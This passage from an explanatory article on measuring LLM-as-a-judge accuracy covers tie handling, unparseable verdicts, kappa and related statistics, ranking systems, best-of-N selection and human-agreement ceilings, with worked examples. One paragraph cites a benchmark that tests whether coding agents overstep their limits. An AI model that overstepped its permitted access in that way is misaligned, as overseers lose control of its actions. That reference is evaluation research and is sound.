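| Judge | Ties kept (chance 33%) | Votes | Ties dropped (chance 50%) | Votes |
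|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing pairs | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-4, scoring single answers | 60% | 2,968 | 85% | 1,761 |
| GPT-3.5, comparing pairs | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude, comparing pairs | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 |

With ties kept, GPT-4 leads Claude by 11 points. With ties dropped, it leads by 3. GPT-3.5 and Claude even change places.

The vote counts explain most of this. GPT-4's last column has 469 more votes than Claude's, and since the human votes are nearly the same for every judge, the difference comes from the judges' verdicts. Claude ended up with a tie far more often, largely because its verdict changed with the order of the answers and the rule turned each reversal into a tie. In the last two columns, GPT-4 matches about 1,690 human choices of a winner and Claude about 1,240. Dropping ties hides this difference of roughly 450 matches because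 it removes the pairs on which Claude had no stable verdict from Claude's denominator. With ties kept, Claude also matches about 380 of the voters' ties, compared with GPT-4's 270. This reduces the difference to about 340 votes, which is GPT-4's 11-point lead.

Dropping ties therefore favours a judge that abstains on hard items. Flips are most common when two answers are close, so dropping ties removes many of the difficult pairs from an inconsistent judge's score and leaves the easy ones. A more decisive judge is scored on more of the difficult pairs. The 87% and the 84% come from different sets of pairs, and the set behind the 84% is probably easier.

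Keeping ties has a flaw too, because it can reward a judge that never compares the answers. Under Zheng and colleagues' first set-up, a judge that always picks the first answer is counted as always declaring a tie. It earns a point whenever the voter chose a tie, so it would score 33% on a set where a third of the votes are ties.

The phrase "ties excluded" can also mean two things. Zheng and colleagues remove a pair if either the voter or the judge declares a tie. Norman and colleagues remove it only if the human label is a tie, so a judge that declares a tie on any remaining pair is marked wrong. This second rule scores every judge on the same pairs and doesn't reward abstaining. Scores from the two papers can't be compared, even if both papers use MT-Bench and report excluding ties.

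### Outputs without a readable verdict

The program that extracts the verdict from the judge's text can fail. Vicuna-13B, which Zheng and colleagues also tried as a judge, often wrote something like "Answer A is better than answer B" where the prompt asked for a letter in brackets. The program could not read 22.5% to 78.8% of its outputs, depending on the prompt. In Tan and colleagues' tests, one version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 showings. Its outputs included "10/10" and "Neither A nor B".

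Testers handle unreadable outputs in different ways. Tan and colleagues gave judges using one of their prompts a second chance to finish and state a verdict. *LaoBench* (2025), which uses judges to rank chatbots in the Lao language, asks once more and, if that fails, records a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. Nandakishore's program defaults to the first valid label, which is right about half the time if the better answer is equally likely to be in either position.

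Shaik and colleagues excluded every pair for which any of their four judges broke the required format in either order, which reduced 620 JudgeBench pairs to 534. All four judges are then compared on the same pairs, but the result depends on how well the weakest judge follows the format. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B had only 1,831 usable comparisons out of 2,400, while Qwen3-8B had 2,396. Llama still reached a verdict in 99.4% of its outputs. Most of its unusable comparisons failed a strict format check, and a more lenient parser would have kept many of them.

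These rules could decide whether the new judge scores higher than the earlier one in the invented example, where it gave 245 correct verdicts against 224 on 350 pairs. Suppose 30 of the earlier judge's 126 errors were unreadable outputs and the new judge had none. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, the new judge scores 70% and the earlier one 64%. If they earn half a point each, the earlier judge scores 68.3%. If they are excluded, the earlier judge scores 224 out of 320, which is also 70%, and the improvement disappears.

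This risk is greatest when the new judge had special training and the earlier one did not. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a judge in training receives a reward of 4 for the correct ranking and −8 for an unreadable verdict, a lower total than any readable verdict can get. This training is sensible because an unreadable verdict is useless in practice, but part of the accuracy gain may come from better formatting, which the earlier judge could also have achieved with a clearer prompt or a second attempt.

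### One set of verdicts, four scores

Suppose two judges see 100 pairs in both orders, and every pair has a correct answer. Judge X is right in both orders on 62 pairs, flips on 12 and is wrong in both orders on 26. Judge Y is right in both orders on 55 pairs, flips on 20, is wrong in both orders on 13 and gives unreadable outputs on the other 12.

| Rule | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders, all else wrong | 62/100 = 62.0% | 55/100 = 55.0% |
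| Average of both orders, unreadable outputs wrong | 68/100 = 68.0% | 65/100 = 65.0% |
| Average of both orders, unreadable outputs left out | 68/100 = 68.0% | 65/88 = 73.9% |
| Flips and unreadable outputs left out | 62/88 = 70.5% | 55/68 = 80.9% |

Judge X leads by 7 points under the first rule and trails by more than 10 under the last. It has more correct verdicts in every row, so Judge Y leads under the last rule only because its score is computed over fewer pairs. Readers can detect this if the paper gives the number of pairs behind each percentage. Without those counts, Judge Y's 80.9% looks like clear progress over Judge X's 70.5%.

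### Turning single scores into a winner

A judge that scores two answers separately has no position bias between them, but it often gives them the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score different attempts at reading a table from a document. The judge gave equal scores to 49.1% of non-identical pairs of attempts on one dataset and 37.5% on another. In many of these tied pairs, the two attempts clearly differed in quality.

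The tie rule then has a large effect. Suppose a judge gives the better answer the higher score on 50 of 100 pairs, the lower score on 20 and an equal score on 30. Its accuracy is 50% if equal scores count as wrong, 65% if they earn half a point and 71.4% if they are left out. When the table-reading study used a judge to pick the best of eight attempts, the average gain in quality was 0.0053 if the earliest tied attempt won, 0.0023 if the latest won and 0.0071 if the winner was chosen at random from those tied. With only 40 tables, none of the three results was distinguishable from choosing among all eight attempts at random.

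According to Nandakishore, when the correct answer ties for the top score, RewardBench 2 gives the judge one point divided by the number of tied answers. To reduce ties, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* has a judge score each of the four answers from 1 to 10 several times and averages the scores. An answer scored 8, 8 and 7 then beats one scored 8, 7 and 7, although a single call might have given both an 8.

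The grading scale can also affect how closely a judge's scores match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Everyone scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the scores are identical and falls as they diverge.

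| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and 0–10 worst, but the lead over 0–100 was small. The best scale also depended on the task. On the MT-Bench items, 0–10 did best at 0.570, followed by 0–5 at 0.517 and 0–100 at 0.470. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences are weak evidence for choosing a scale. Single models also did worse than the average of all six, ranging on the 0–5 scale from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

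Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared each model with itself across the three scales, after converting all scores to a common range. Averaged over the models, agreement was about 0.95 on items about toxicity and moral choices but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. Changing the scale can therefore alter a judge's scores on open-ended questions even if the model and the answers stay the same.

These figures don't show how often changing the scale would change which answer in a pair wins. If a judge added half a point to every score, its intraclass correlation with people would change, but its pairwise verdicts would stay the same. To find out whether a 0–5 scale makes a judge better at choosing between answers, a tester would need to convert the scores from each scale into winners and count the correct ones under the same tie rule.

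## Statistics of agreement and what each one hides

After deciding how to treat order, ties and unreadable outputs, a tester still has to reduce the verdicts to one number. Accuracy is the usual choice for pairs. Papers also report kappa, alpha, balanced accuracy and correlations, and the same verdicts can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### One table worked through every statistic

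Suppose a judge checks 100 single steps in the work of AI agents. People have marked 80 of the steps as sound and 20 as faulty. The judge is strict:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Faulty step | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the human labels on 56 of the 80 sound steps and 18 of the 20 faulty ones, for a raw agreement of (56 + 18) / 100 = 74%. A judge that approves every step gets 80%, so with skewed labels a useless judge can score higher than one that catches most of the faults.

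Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same totals but their verdicts were unrelated. People call 80% of the steps sound and the judge approves 58%, so both would say "sound" on 0.80 × 0.58 = 46.4% of the steps. Both would say "faulty" on 0.20 × 0.42 = 8.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 54.8%, and κ = (0.74 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) = 0.42. For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is 80%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

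Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 0.26. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is how often two marks would differ if drawn at random from a pool of all 200 marks, the people's and the judge's. The pool has 138 marks of "sound" and 62 of "faulty", so *D*ₑ = 2 × 138 × 62 / (200 × 199) = 0.43 and α = 0.40. Alpha is a little lower than kappa here because pooling the marks penalises the judge for rejecting twice as many steps as people do. Researchers often choose alpha because it also works with more than two raters, with missing marks, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

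Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels. The strict judge rejects 90% of the faulty steps (its sensitivity) and approves 70% of the sound ones (its specificity), which average 80%. Youden's J puts the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60.

Rank correlation compares only the order of items. For Spearman's ρ, rank the *n* items once by each rater's scores and let *d* be the difference between an item's two ranks. Without ties,

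ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a judge ranks four chatbots correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.80 and τ is 0.67. The 100 steps have only two levels, so many pairs are tied, but the versions of ρ and τ that allow for ties both equal 0.49.

| Statistic | Strict judge | Judge that approves everything |
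|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 74% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.49 | undefined |

### When one label is rare

The same reversal happens with real judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues compared two judges in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher raw agreement (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is also higher for B (0.42 to 0.38).

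Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because developers usually use such judges to find out which of two models misbehaves more often, and an imperfect judge multiplies the difference between the models' rates by exactly J. The strict judge above has a J of 0.60. If one model makes faulty steps 10% of the time and another 20%, the judge will reject 36% and 42% of their steps, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. With a J of 0, the gap disappears. This assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, which is false if it is more lenient towards one model's style.

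In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy. The judges' error rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were worse than guessing, and the advantage might differ among judges good enough to use.

Skewed labels can also lower kappa for a good judge. A judge that is right on 90% of faulty steps and 90% of sound ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the steps are faulty. If only 20 in 1,000 are faulty, raw agreement and balanced accuracy are still 90%, but chance agreement rises to 87% and kappa falls to 0.24. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Part of the fall reflects a real problem, however, because 98 of the 116 steps the judge now rejects are sound. Someone who has to check every rejection would find the kappa of 0.24 more informative than the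 balanced accuracy of 90%.

The paradox can be too easy an excuse for a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, and compares LLM judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on file-reading violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes such values largely to the rarity of violations, which lets a few disagreements push kappa below zero despite high raw agreement. But rarity alone doesn't make kappa negative. If people flag two runs out of 100 and the judge flags one other run, they agree on 97 runs and kappa is −0.01, even though the judge missed both violations. When violations are this rare, a negative kappa probably means that the judge and the people flagged different runs. With so few cases, it's weak evidence for or against the judge.

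Some researchers replace kappa when labels are skewed, and their complaint is reasonable. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two raters may both call most items sound because they correctly recognise that most are sound, and kappa gives no credit for that expertise. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for deliberately skewed test sets and reports raw agreement with two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. AC1 uses kappa's formula with a lower estimate of chance agreement when labels are skewed. Both substitutes avoid the paradox, but on the 100 steps they score the useless judge that approves everything higher (PABAK 0.60, AC1 0.76) than the strict judge (PABAK 0.48, AC1 0.55).

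Tests on pairs mostly avoid these problems. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second and there are no ties, chance agreement is one half whatever the judge does. Kappa and J then both equal twice the accuracy minus one, and balanced accuracy equals accuracy. Balanced accuracy also equals accuracy when the split is uneven, provided the judge is equally accurate in both positions. In the invented example of 350 pairs, the new judge's 70% becomes a kappa of 0.40 and the earlier judge's 64% becomes 0.28. The lead grows from 0.06 to 0.12 although the verdicts are the same, so a kappa from one paper can't be compared directly with an accuracy from another.

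### Right order, wrong scores

Rank correlation, like a test on pairs, misses scores that are all too high or all too low. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges with human ratings of legal search results and answers on a scale of 1 to 4. Three of them show how far the statistics can diverge:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Spearman's ρ |
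|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Llama 2 has the lowest raw agreement of all six judges, barely above the 25% expected from random scores, but the second-highest rank correlation. It is nearly useless for deciding whether an answer deserves a 3, though it might be adequate for sorting answers from worst to best. GPT-4o's alpha is twice its kappa on the same ratings, probably because this alpha gives partial credit for near misses, while plain kappa counts a 3 and a 1 as equally wrong when the human score is 4.

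A high correlation is easier to reach than close agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between people.

### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench items, the 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 RewardBench pairs. Repeated runs and swapped orders brought the total to about 541,000 judgments. The table gives their results, with averages over the 21 judges. The gap is raw agreement minus kappa, in percentage points, so 83.0% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.444 give a gap of 38.6 points.

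| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw agreement | 83.0% | 79.1% | 91.2% |
| Range of raw agreement | 78.8–85.1% | 64.5–96.4% | 82.9–95.6% |
| Range of kappa | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |
| Average gap between raw agreement and kappa | 38.6 points | 24.0 points | 10.4 points |

Kappa varies more than four times as widely on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, score 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. People often disagree in their MT-Bench votes, so no judge can match all of them. JudgeBench's labels are checked, so a strong judge can score further above a weak one.

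Judges' ranks also change from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B is 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the full table of ranks shows this drop of 15.) Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks. The MT-Bench ranks deserve little weight because only 0.03 of kappa separates 5th place from 15th. The differences are far larger on JudgeBench, where Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.283 and MiniMax M2.7 scores 0.715.

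Norman and colleagues switched off or tightly limited reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and left the Claude models' optional reasoning off, as they did in their tests of answer order. This probably lowered the JudgeBench scores most, because reasoning should help most on hard problems. The models might rank differently with reasoning on.

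Norman and colleagues attribute the large MT-Bench gap to chance agreement. Each item has three possible labels (A, B or tie), so they put chance agreement at about one third and write that raw agreement of 80–85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with 85% agreement and chance at one third, the formula gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With chance at one half, it gives 0.70. Chance agreement would have to be about 71% to bring kappa down to 0.48, which would require one label to dominate the set.

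More likely, the two numbers cover different items. The paper defines its raw agreement as excluding ties, but it describes its kappa as the standard formula, mentions no exclusion, and discusses it in terms of all three labels. If kappa is 0.48 and chance agreement is one third, raw agreement on the same items must be about 65%. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same figure for GPT-4 on MT-Bench in 2023, with 66% agreement when ties were included and 85% when they weren't. On this reading, including ties accounts for about 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, and the correction for chance accounts for about 17. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't say that its kappa includes ties, but it fits the numbers better than the paper's own explanation, which doesn't fit them.

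The smaller gaps on the other benchmarks need another explanation too. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

*p*ₒ − κ = *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

When two labels are equally common, this gap equals 1 − *p*ₒ, the judge's error rate. The average error rate is 20.9% on JudgeBench and 8.8% on RewardBench, close to the reported gaps of 24.0 and 10.4 points. The gap is therefore small on RewardBench mainly because judges make few errors there. Norman and colleagues attribute it instead to the change from three balanced labels to two imbalanced ones, but that change raises chance agreement, which would widen the gap if accuracy stayed the same.

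The two columns seem to differ in more than the correction for chance, even on JudgeBench, where no label is a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement there than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Both judges match nearly all of the same labels, so their chance agreement must be nearly the same and can't explain the reversal. Perhaps only one column counts ties or unreadable outputs from the judge.

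It still makes sense to report kappa beside raw agreement, provided that both cover the same items. The spread on JudgeBench is wide even without kappa, since raw agreement ranges over 32 points there and only 6 on MT-Bench.

Norman and colleagues also used alpha to measure how well a judge agrees with itself over repeated runs. A judge that repeats the same mistakes also gets a high alpha. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.979 on JudgeBench, close to perfect, although its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289.

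### From single verdicts to a ranking of systems

Developers often use a judge to rank systems, such as several chatbots or several versions of one, by adding up its verdicts over many prompts. Random errors partly cancel out in the total, while errors that favour one system accumulate.

Suppose chatbot X gives a better answer than chatbot Y on 600 of 1,000 prompts. A judge that is right 65% of the time, with errors spread evenly, will pick X on about 390 of those 600 prompts and 140 of the other 400. That makes 530 in all, so it still ranks X first. Another judge is right 75% of the time, but all 250 of its errors favour Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. It picks X on only 350 prompts and ranks Y first, even though it is 10 points more accurate than the first judge.

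In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges compare the answers of 18 chatbots. They turned each judge's verdicts into a ranking and compared it with the Chatbot Arena ranking from July 2024. The table shows Spearman's ρ for four of the judges on two sets of prompts.

| Judge | Arena Hard prompts | Alpaca Eval prompts |
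|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.49 |

For Qwen, the choice of prompts matters almost as much as the choice of judge, with its correlation falling by 0.35 when the prompts change. Correlation also depends on the form of the question. GPT-4o's correlation on the Alpaca Eval prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.66 when it had to choose among five degrees of preference instead of picking a winner.

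Gao and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences on the answers of 22 systems, to test whether accuracy on single pairs predicts these results. They ranked the judges once by accuracy on the pairs and once by how well each judge's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking. The two orders differed substantially, although they came from the same prompts, answers and human verdicts. The order based on system rankings was much closer to the results from Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, which used other prompts and other systems. A test on ranking other chatbots is therefore a better guide to choosing a judge for ranking chatbots than accuracy on pairs. The judges in this study are now old, but the difference between random and one-sided errors doesn't depend on their age.

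High correlations also depend heavily on easy comparisons. When Gao and colleagues kept only chatbots with close Arena ratings, almost every judge's agreement with the human ranking dropped sharply. With GPT-4o as the judge and Alpaca Eval prompts, Kendall's τ fell by about 25 points at a rating difference of around 40, where people prefer the stronger chatbot only about 56% of the time. Developers comparing two versions of the same model usually face differences of this size or smaller.

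Raw agreement also hides which pairs a judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs. Judges whose errors were concentrated on pairs of items that differed greatly in quality recovered the true ranking much less accurately than judges whose errors were spread evenly. Placing the worst item above the best distorts a ranking more than swapping two neighbours, but raw agreement counts each as one error.

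Brocai and Becker then had six models rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. The small model Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Over the 12 combinations of model and text collection, consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted a good ranking (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on close pairs barely did (0.25). Twelve results from school writing are limited evidence about chatbots. Brocai and Becker also acknowledge that a judge that can't separate close items doesn't help someone comparing two strong models.

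### Picking the best of several answers

Judges also select the best of several answers to one prompt. Each selection depends on a few verdicts about answers that may be very similar, so the judge's errors don't average out. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would find acceptable.

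Most of that correlation is irrelevant to selection. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and differences between prompts account for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge can track these differences without being able to identify the best answer to a given prompt. When Landesberg compared only answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

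Landesberg measures the practical result as recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks).

GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, its pick is random and has an expected quality of 0.74, the average of the four.

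Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly helped a great deal in one test but not in another. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of these pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the figures. Direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, recovery was 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with scoring on 100 prompts. For GPT-5, it was 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts that the small test can't settle which method is better.

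Easy items inflate these statistics, just as they inflate accuracy. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart.

Five judges scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
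|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation exaggerates how useful each judge is, but it ranks the five in the same order as recovery does, so it would have worked for choosing among them. The correlation within prompts, which Landesberg recommends, reverses two of them. Landesberg uses the reference scores supplied with the dataset as given, so how well they reflect people's preferences is uncertain. A separate check on mathematics answers, with correctness as the standard, found a recovery of 30%, so the low recovery in the main test isn't only a product of those scores.

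Accuracy on pairs avoids one of these faults, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. It can still mislead if the test pairs are easier than the real choices. In the invented example, the new judge's 21 additional correct verdicts might all come from pairs that compare a strong chatbot with a weak one, in which case it would be no better at choosing among four drafts from a single chatbot. A gain on pairs of similar answers, written by the kind of model that will produce the drafts, is much more likely to carry over. For ranking chatbots, the same gain helps only if the remaining errors don't favour one of them.

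## Human disagreement and the highest score a judge can reach

When two people vote differently on the same pair of answers, no verdict can agree with both, so the highest score a judge can reach on a test based on human votes is below 100%. The gap depends on how often people disagree and on whether they disagree by mistake or because they want different things.

### How often people agree

Zheng and colleagues compared the votes of different people, mostly graduate students, on the same MT-Bench answers. On first-turn questions, two voters agreed in 63% of 721 comparisons when a tie counted as a third option, and in 81% of 479 comparisons when neither had voted for a tie. On the follow-up questions, they agreed in 67% of 707 comparisons with ties and 82% of 474 without. Zheng and colleagues also voted on some of the pairs themselves. They agreed with each other in 69% of comparisons with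 ties and 87% without, but there were only 49 and 31 of these comparisons.

Agreement on other sets of pairs depends on the question people are asked. It was 94% on LLMBar, where only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), four annotators answered a vaguer question, which of two answers put more emphasis on a given value. They agreed with each other about 64% of the time (kappa 0.41).

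Human agreement varies even more widely in ratings of single answers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of software engineering ratings, including ratings of commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what they changed and why. For *Judge's Verdict*, professionals with relevant expertise compared chatbot answers with a reference answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

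| What people rated | Raters | Number of ratings | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked against a reference | 3 professionals per answer | 5,982 | 0.79 |
| Code summaries, adequacy of content | 3 annotators per summary | 3,489 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, explanation of why | 6 volunteers | 2,400 | 0.69 |
| Commit messages, account of what changed | 6 volunteers | 2,400 | 0.57 |
| Code summaries, conciseness | 3 annotators per summary | 3,489 | 0.52 |
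| Code summaries, fluency | 3 annotators per summary | 3,489 | 0.50 |
| Readability of Java code | 9 computer science students | 1,116 | 0.23 |

People agree most when they can check an answer against something, and least when the question is one of taste.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, though. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) examined the crowd ratings in SummEval, a set of 1,600 rated summaries. In 807 records, the five crowd ratings were identical copies, which would count as perfect agreement. Yet the average crowd ratings barely correlated with those of three experts (0.01 to 0.07).

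### How wrong labels shrink scores and gains

Suppose that every pair has one right preference, and that a share *e* of the labels records the wrong one, at random. A judge with a true accuracy of *a* then scores a point in two situations. Either the judge and the label are both right, or they are both wrong, since with two options two errors always coincide:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

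A perfect judge has *a* = 1 and scores only 1 − *e*. When two judges take the same test, the first *e* in the last expression cancels out of the difference between them, which leaves

measured gain = (1 − 2*e*) × true gain.

Nobody can observe *e* directly, but human–human agreement gives an estimate. If two people each err independently at rate *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *p* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Solving for *e* gives

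*e* = (1 − √(2*p* − 1)) / 2.

For MT-Bench without ties, *p* is 0.81 and *e* is about 0.11, so a judge can score at most about 89%, and a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.9 points.

| Human–human agreement | Estimated share of wrong labels | Score of a perfect judge | A true gain of 10 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 8.9 points |
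| 81% | 10.6% | 89.4% | 7.9 points |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 6.3 points |
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 4.5 points |

Including ties further lowers the highest score a judge can reach. With ties included, humans agree with each other on 63% of MT-Bench votes. If wrong labels are split evenly between the two wrong options, that agreement rate implies that about 22% of labels are wrong and that a perfect judge would score 78%.

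In the invented example of 350 pairs, the new judge scores 70% and the earlier one 64%. If each label is a single vote with MT-Bench's level of noise, a perfect judge would match about 313 of the 350 labels on average. The new judge's true accuracy would then be about 75.4% and the earlier one's about 67.8%, so the real gain would be 7.6 points instead of 6. If the labels come from reliable automatic checks, as in JudgeBench, the 6-point gain needs almost no correction.

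A research group can raise the highest score a judge can reach by collecting more votes per pair. If each vote has a 10.6% chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent votes is wrong about 3% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 97%, and a true gain of 10 points would appear as 9.4.

### What the 89% assumes

The calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If many of them prefer the longer answer even when it is worse, they will agree on wrong labels, and the agreement rate will make the labels look more accurate than they are.

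The ceiling also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the voters' errors. Suppose 11 of 100 labels are wrong because the voters chose the longer answer. A judge with the same weakness, but no other, would choose those 11 answers too and score 100%. A judge can therefore score above the ceiling, and such a score may be a sign that it shares the voters' bias.

The error rate also has to be the same on every pair, which is unlikely. Suppose everyone agrees on 62% of the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the other 38%. Two people will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 81%. The best possible judge can also match only half the votes on the second group, so its ceiling is 81%. When people agree 81% of the time, the ceiling can therefore be anywhere from 81% to 89%, depending on how unevenly the disagreement is spread.

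Norman and colleagues' results fit a ceiling inside this range, since none of their 21 judges scored above 85.1% on MT-Bench without ties.

The most important assumption is that each pair has one right preference, and *Jury Duty* (Joty, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. The study collected ratings of 626 image-prompt combinations, covering food, fashion and architecture, from one group of annotators for the United States and another for mainland China. Annotators agreed well within each group, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.74, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. Joty selected the contested items because they split the groups, so this correlation doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. But on such items, the formula would treat consistent opinions as random errors, and an average of all the ratings might represent neither group.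 Joty recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

Even where a majority opinion exists, a few votes may not reveal it. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the majority of three random voters will prefer B about 35% of the time. Lyu and colleagues cite ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled how one sentence relates to another, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority label changed for 25% of the items selected from one older dataset and 32% of those selected from another.

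### Did GPT-4 agree with people more than people did?

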